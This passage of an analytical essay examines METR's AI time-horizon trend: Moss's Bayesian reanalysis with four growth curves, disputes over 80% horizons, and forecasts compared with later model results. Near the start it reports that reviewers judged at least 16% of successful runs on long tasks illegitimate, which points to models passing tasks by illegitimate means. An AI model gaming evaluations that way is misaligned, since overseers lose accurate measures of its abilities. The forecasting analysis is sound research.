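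The drop in the last column comes almost entirely from the five RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry suspects the drop just shows how much a few long tasks can matter. Metavert also reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the successful runs on tasks over eight hours illegitimate.

### Four growth curves for the same data

In a LessWrong reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) examined how much the data reveal about the shape of the trend. Moss jointly fitted task difficulties, model abilities and the growth of ability over time in a Bayesian model, trying four growth curves. A straight line in ability corresponds to steady exponential growth in horizons. The fitted quadratic and power-law curves accelerate, and the saturating curve levels off.

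All four fitted the results about equally well, with the same average squared error (0.067), but they gave very different dates for reaching horizons of one month and 125 years. Some forecasters associate the 125-year horizon with fully automated coding.

| Growth curve | One-month horizon, mean and 95% interval | 125-year horizon, mean and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
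| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The linear and quadratic forecasts are 10 months apart for the one-month horizon and 31 months apart for the 125-year horizon. At 125 years, each curve's mean lies outside the other's 95% interval. Moss also warns that all the intervals are too narrow, because the model treats the human times as known.

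Moss compared the curves by ELPD-LOO, the same kind of leave-one-out score that stacking uses. It is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that a curve gives to each result when fitted to all the others. The four scores differed by at most about 6 points. A 6-point lead means that the better curve gave the omitted results a combined probability about 400 times higher ($e^6$), but that difference is spread over many results. With 228 tasks, even ten AI models produce 2,280 combinations of model and task, and 6 points spread over those raise the average probability by less than 0.3%. An analyst would also have to compare the gap with its standard error, which is hard to estimate when results on related tasks and models vary together.

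Even a clear winner on this score might forecast badly. If we leave out one result for Claude Opus 4.5, we can still estimate the model's ability from its other results and the task's difficulty from other models' results, so the growth curve adds little. Suppose a model's own results determine its horizon to within 0.2 doublings, and models typically lie 0.5 doublings from the curve. The curve then has a weight of $0.2^2/(0.2^2+0.5^2)$, or 14%, in the estimate of the model's ability. If two growth curves differ by half a doubling at that model's release date, the estimated horizons differ by only 5%, which barely changes any prediction about a single result.

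A backtest that predicted the newest models' horizons from their release dates alone would be a better test, but still a limited one. When the quadratic curve reaches one month, the linear curve is 2.3 doublings behind, at about a fifth of a month. That fivefold difference is smaller than the difference between the ends of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, so one more horizon measured that imprecisely might not separate the curves. The 125-year horizon is 1,500 times longer than one month, and no backtest extrapolates nearly that far. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, and the data hardly changed the prior distribution for that date.

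### METR's replies

Kwa commented on the post that METR's data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss then refitted all four curves to the full data, and their scores differed by only about 3 points. A longer history helps only if one smooth curve describes all of it, and Moss found a kink around the start of the newer data.

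On its own page, METR defends the exponential because, for models up to March 2025, it fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve or linear growth in the horizon itself. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because growth shows no sign of slowing, and because small changes in early data would produce very different ceilings. That sensitivity is a good reason not to publish an S-curve forecast, but it also means the data can't rule out a ceiling.

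Kwa and Barry disagreed more strongly with another claim by Moss, that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty for AI models, and Moss argued that METR's figure applied only to a task of average difficulty for its length. Moss said the 80% horizon for a random task would be much shorter, because hard tasks pull the success rate down. Kwa and Barry answered that METR fits its curve to all tasks of each length, so the curve already reflects their varying difficulty. Moss conceded that the original description was wrong.

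The estimates still differed widely. For one recent model, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes and Moss's figure for a random task was 5 minutes, while Barry's Bayesian analysis gave recent models horizons about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspected that Moss's statistical model had counted errors in estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. Switching from tasks of average difficulty to random tasks affects forecast dates less than one might expect. With linear growth, it delays the one-month horizon at 80% success by 20 months.

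### Forecasts and later horizons

We can test the original trend with the same calculation for several doubling times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes in the original paper. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later.

| Doubling time | Source | Forecast for February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 249 days | Slow end of the paper's interval | 2.6 hours |
| 212 days | The paper's central estimate | 3.0 hours |
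| 171 days | Fast end of the paper's interval | 4.0 hours |
| 104 days | Models from 2024 only | 9.9 hours |

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. The paper's whole range was below that, and also below both the 5.3 hours at the bottom of that model's interval and the lowest corrected figure in Barry's analysis. The change of task suite may explain a little of the gap. The trend from 2024 alone came closest, but in early 2025 it rested on one year of data, and a forecaster would have had to guess that the faster pace would last.

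By October 2026, METR's fit to models released since 2023 gave a doubling time of 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days, according to Metavert. That interval doesn't overlap with the original one of 171 to 249 days. Both can be correct for their own periods, since the average pace from 2019 to early 2025 was slower than the pace since.

Forecasters who adjusted for the faster pace could still be too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. After the result for Claude Opus 4.6 a few weeks later, Cotra considered 24 hours much too low and guessed over 100. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* estimated the recent pace at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would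 slow in 2026 or 2027.

METR's suite soon became too easy to settle such questions. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its page and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, followed in November. It adds tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended ones, and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

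The slowdown had apparently not begun by then. METR's recent estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up, based on its work at Anthropic, could mean another break in the trend. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded on 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, and on 35% of its four-to-eight-hour ones. A logistic curve through those two figures would put the 50% horizon at little more than two hours, far below METR's 12 hours for a model released eight months earlier. The comparison is loose because the tasks and scoring methods differ. But METR's bootstrap resamples only its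 own tasks, so its interval doesn't cover a difference of this kind. In a more extreme case from Kwa's note, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. Progress was fast on OpenAI's tasks too, with success on the two-to-four-hour ones doubling between March and October.

In the same note, Kwa argues that the paper's most important numbers are the long-run slope of one doubling every six to seven months and the forecast of a one-month horizon in 2030, rather than the horizon of any particular model. The slope has held up well for 2019 to early 2025, and doubts about task lengths or curves hardly affect it. The 2030 forecast now looks too late. From 12 hours in February 2026, a one-month horizon is 3.8 doublings away, which would take until about April 2028 at the original pace and about June 2027 at the recent one. Reaching it only in 2030 would mean horizons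 doubled about once a year.
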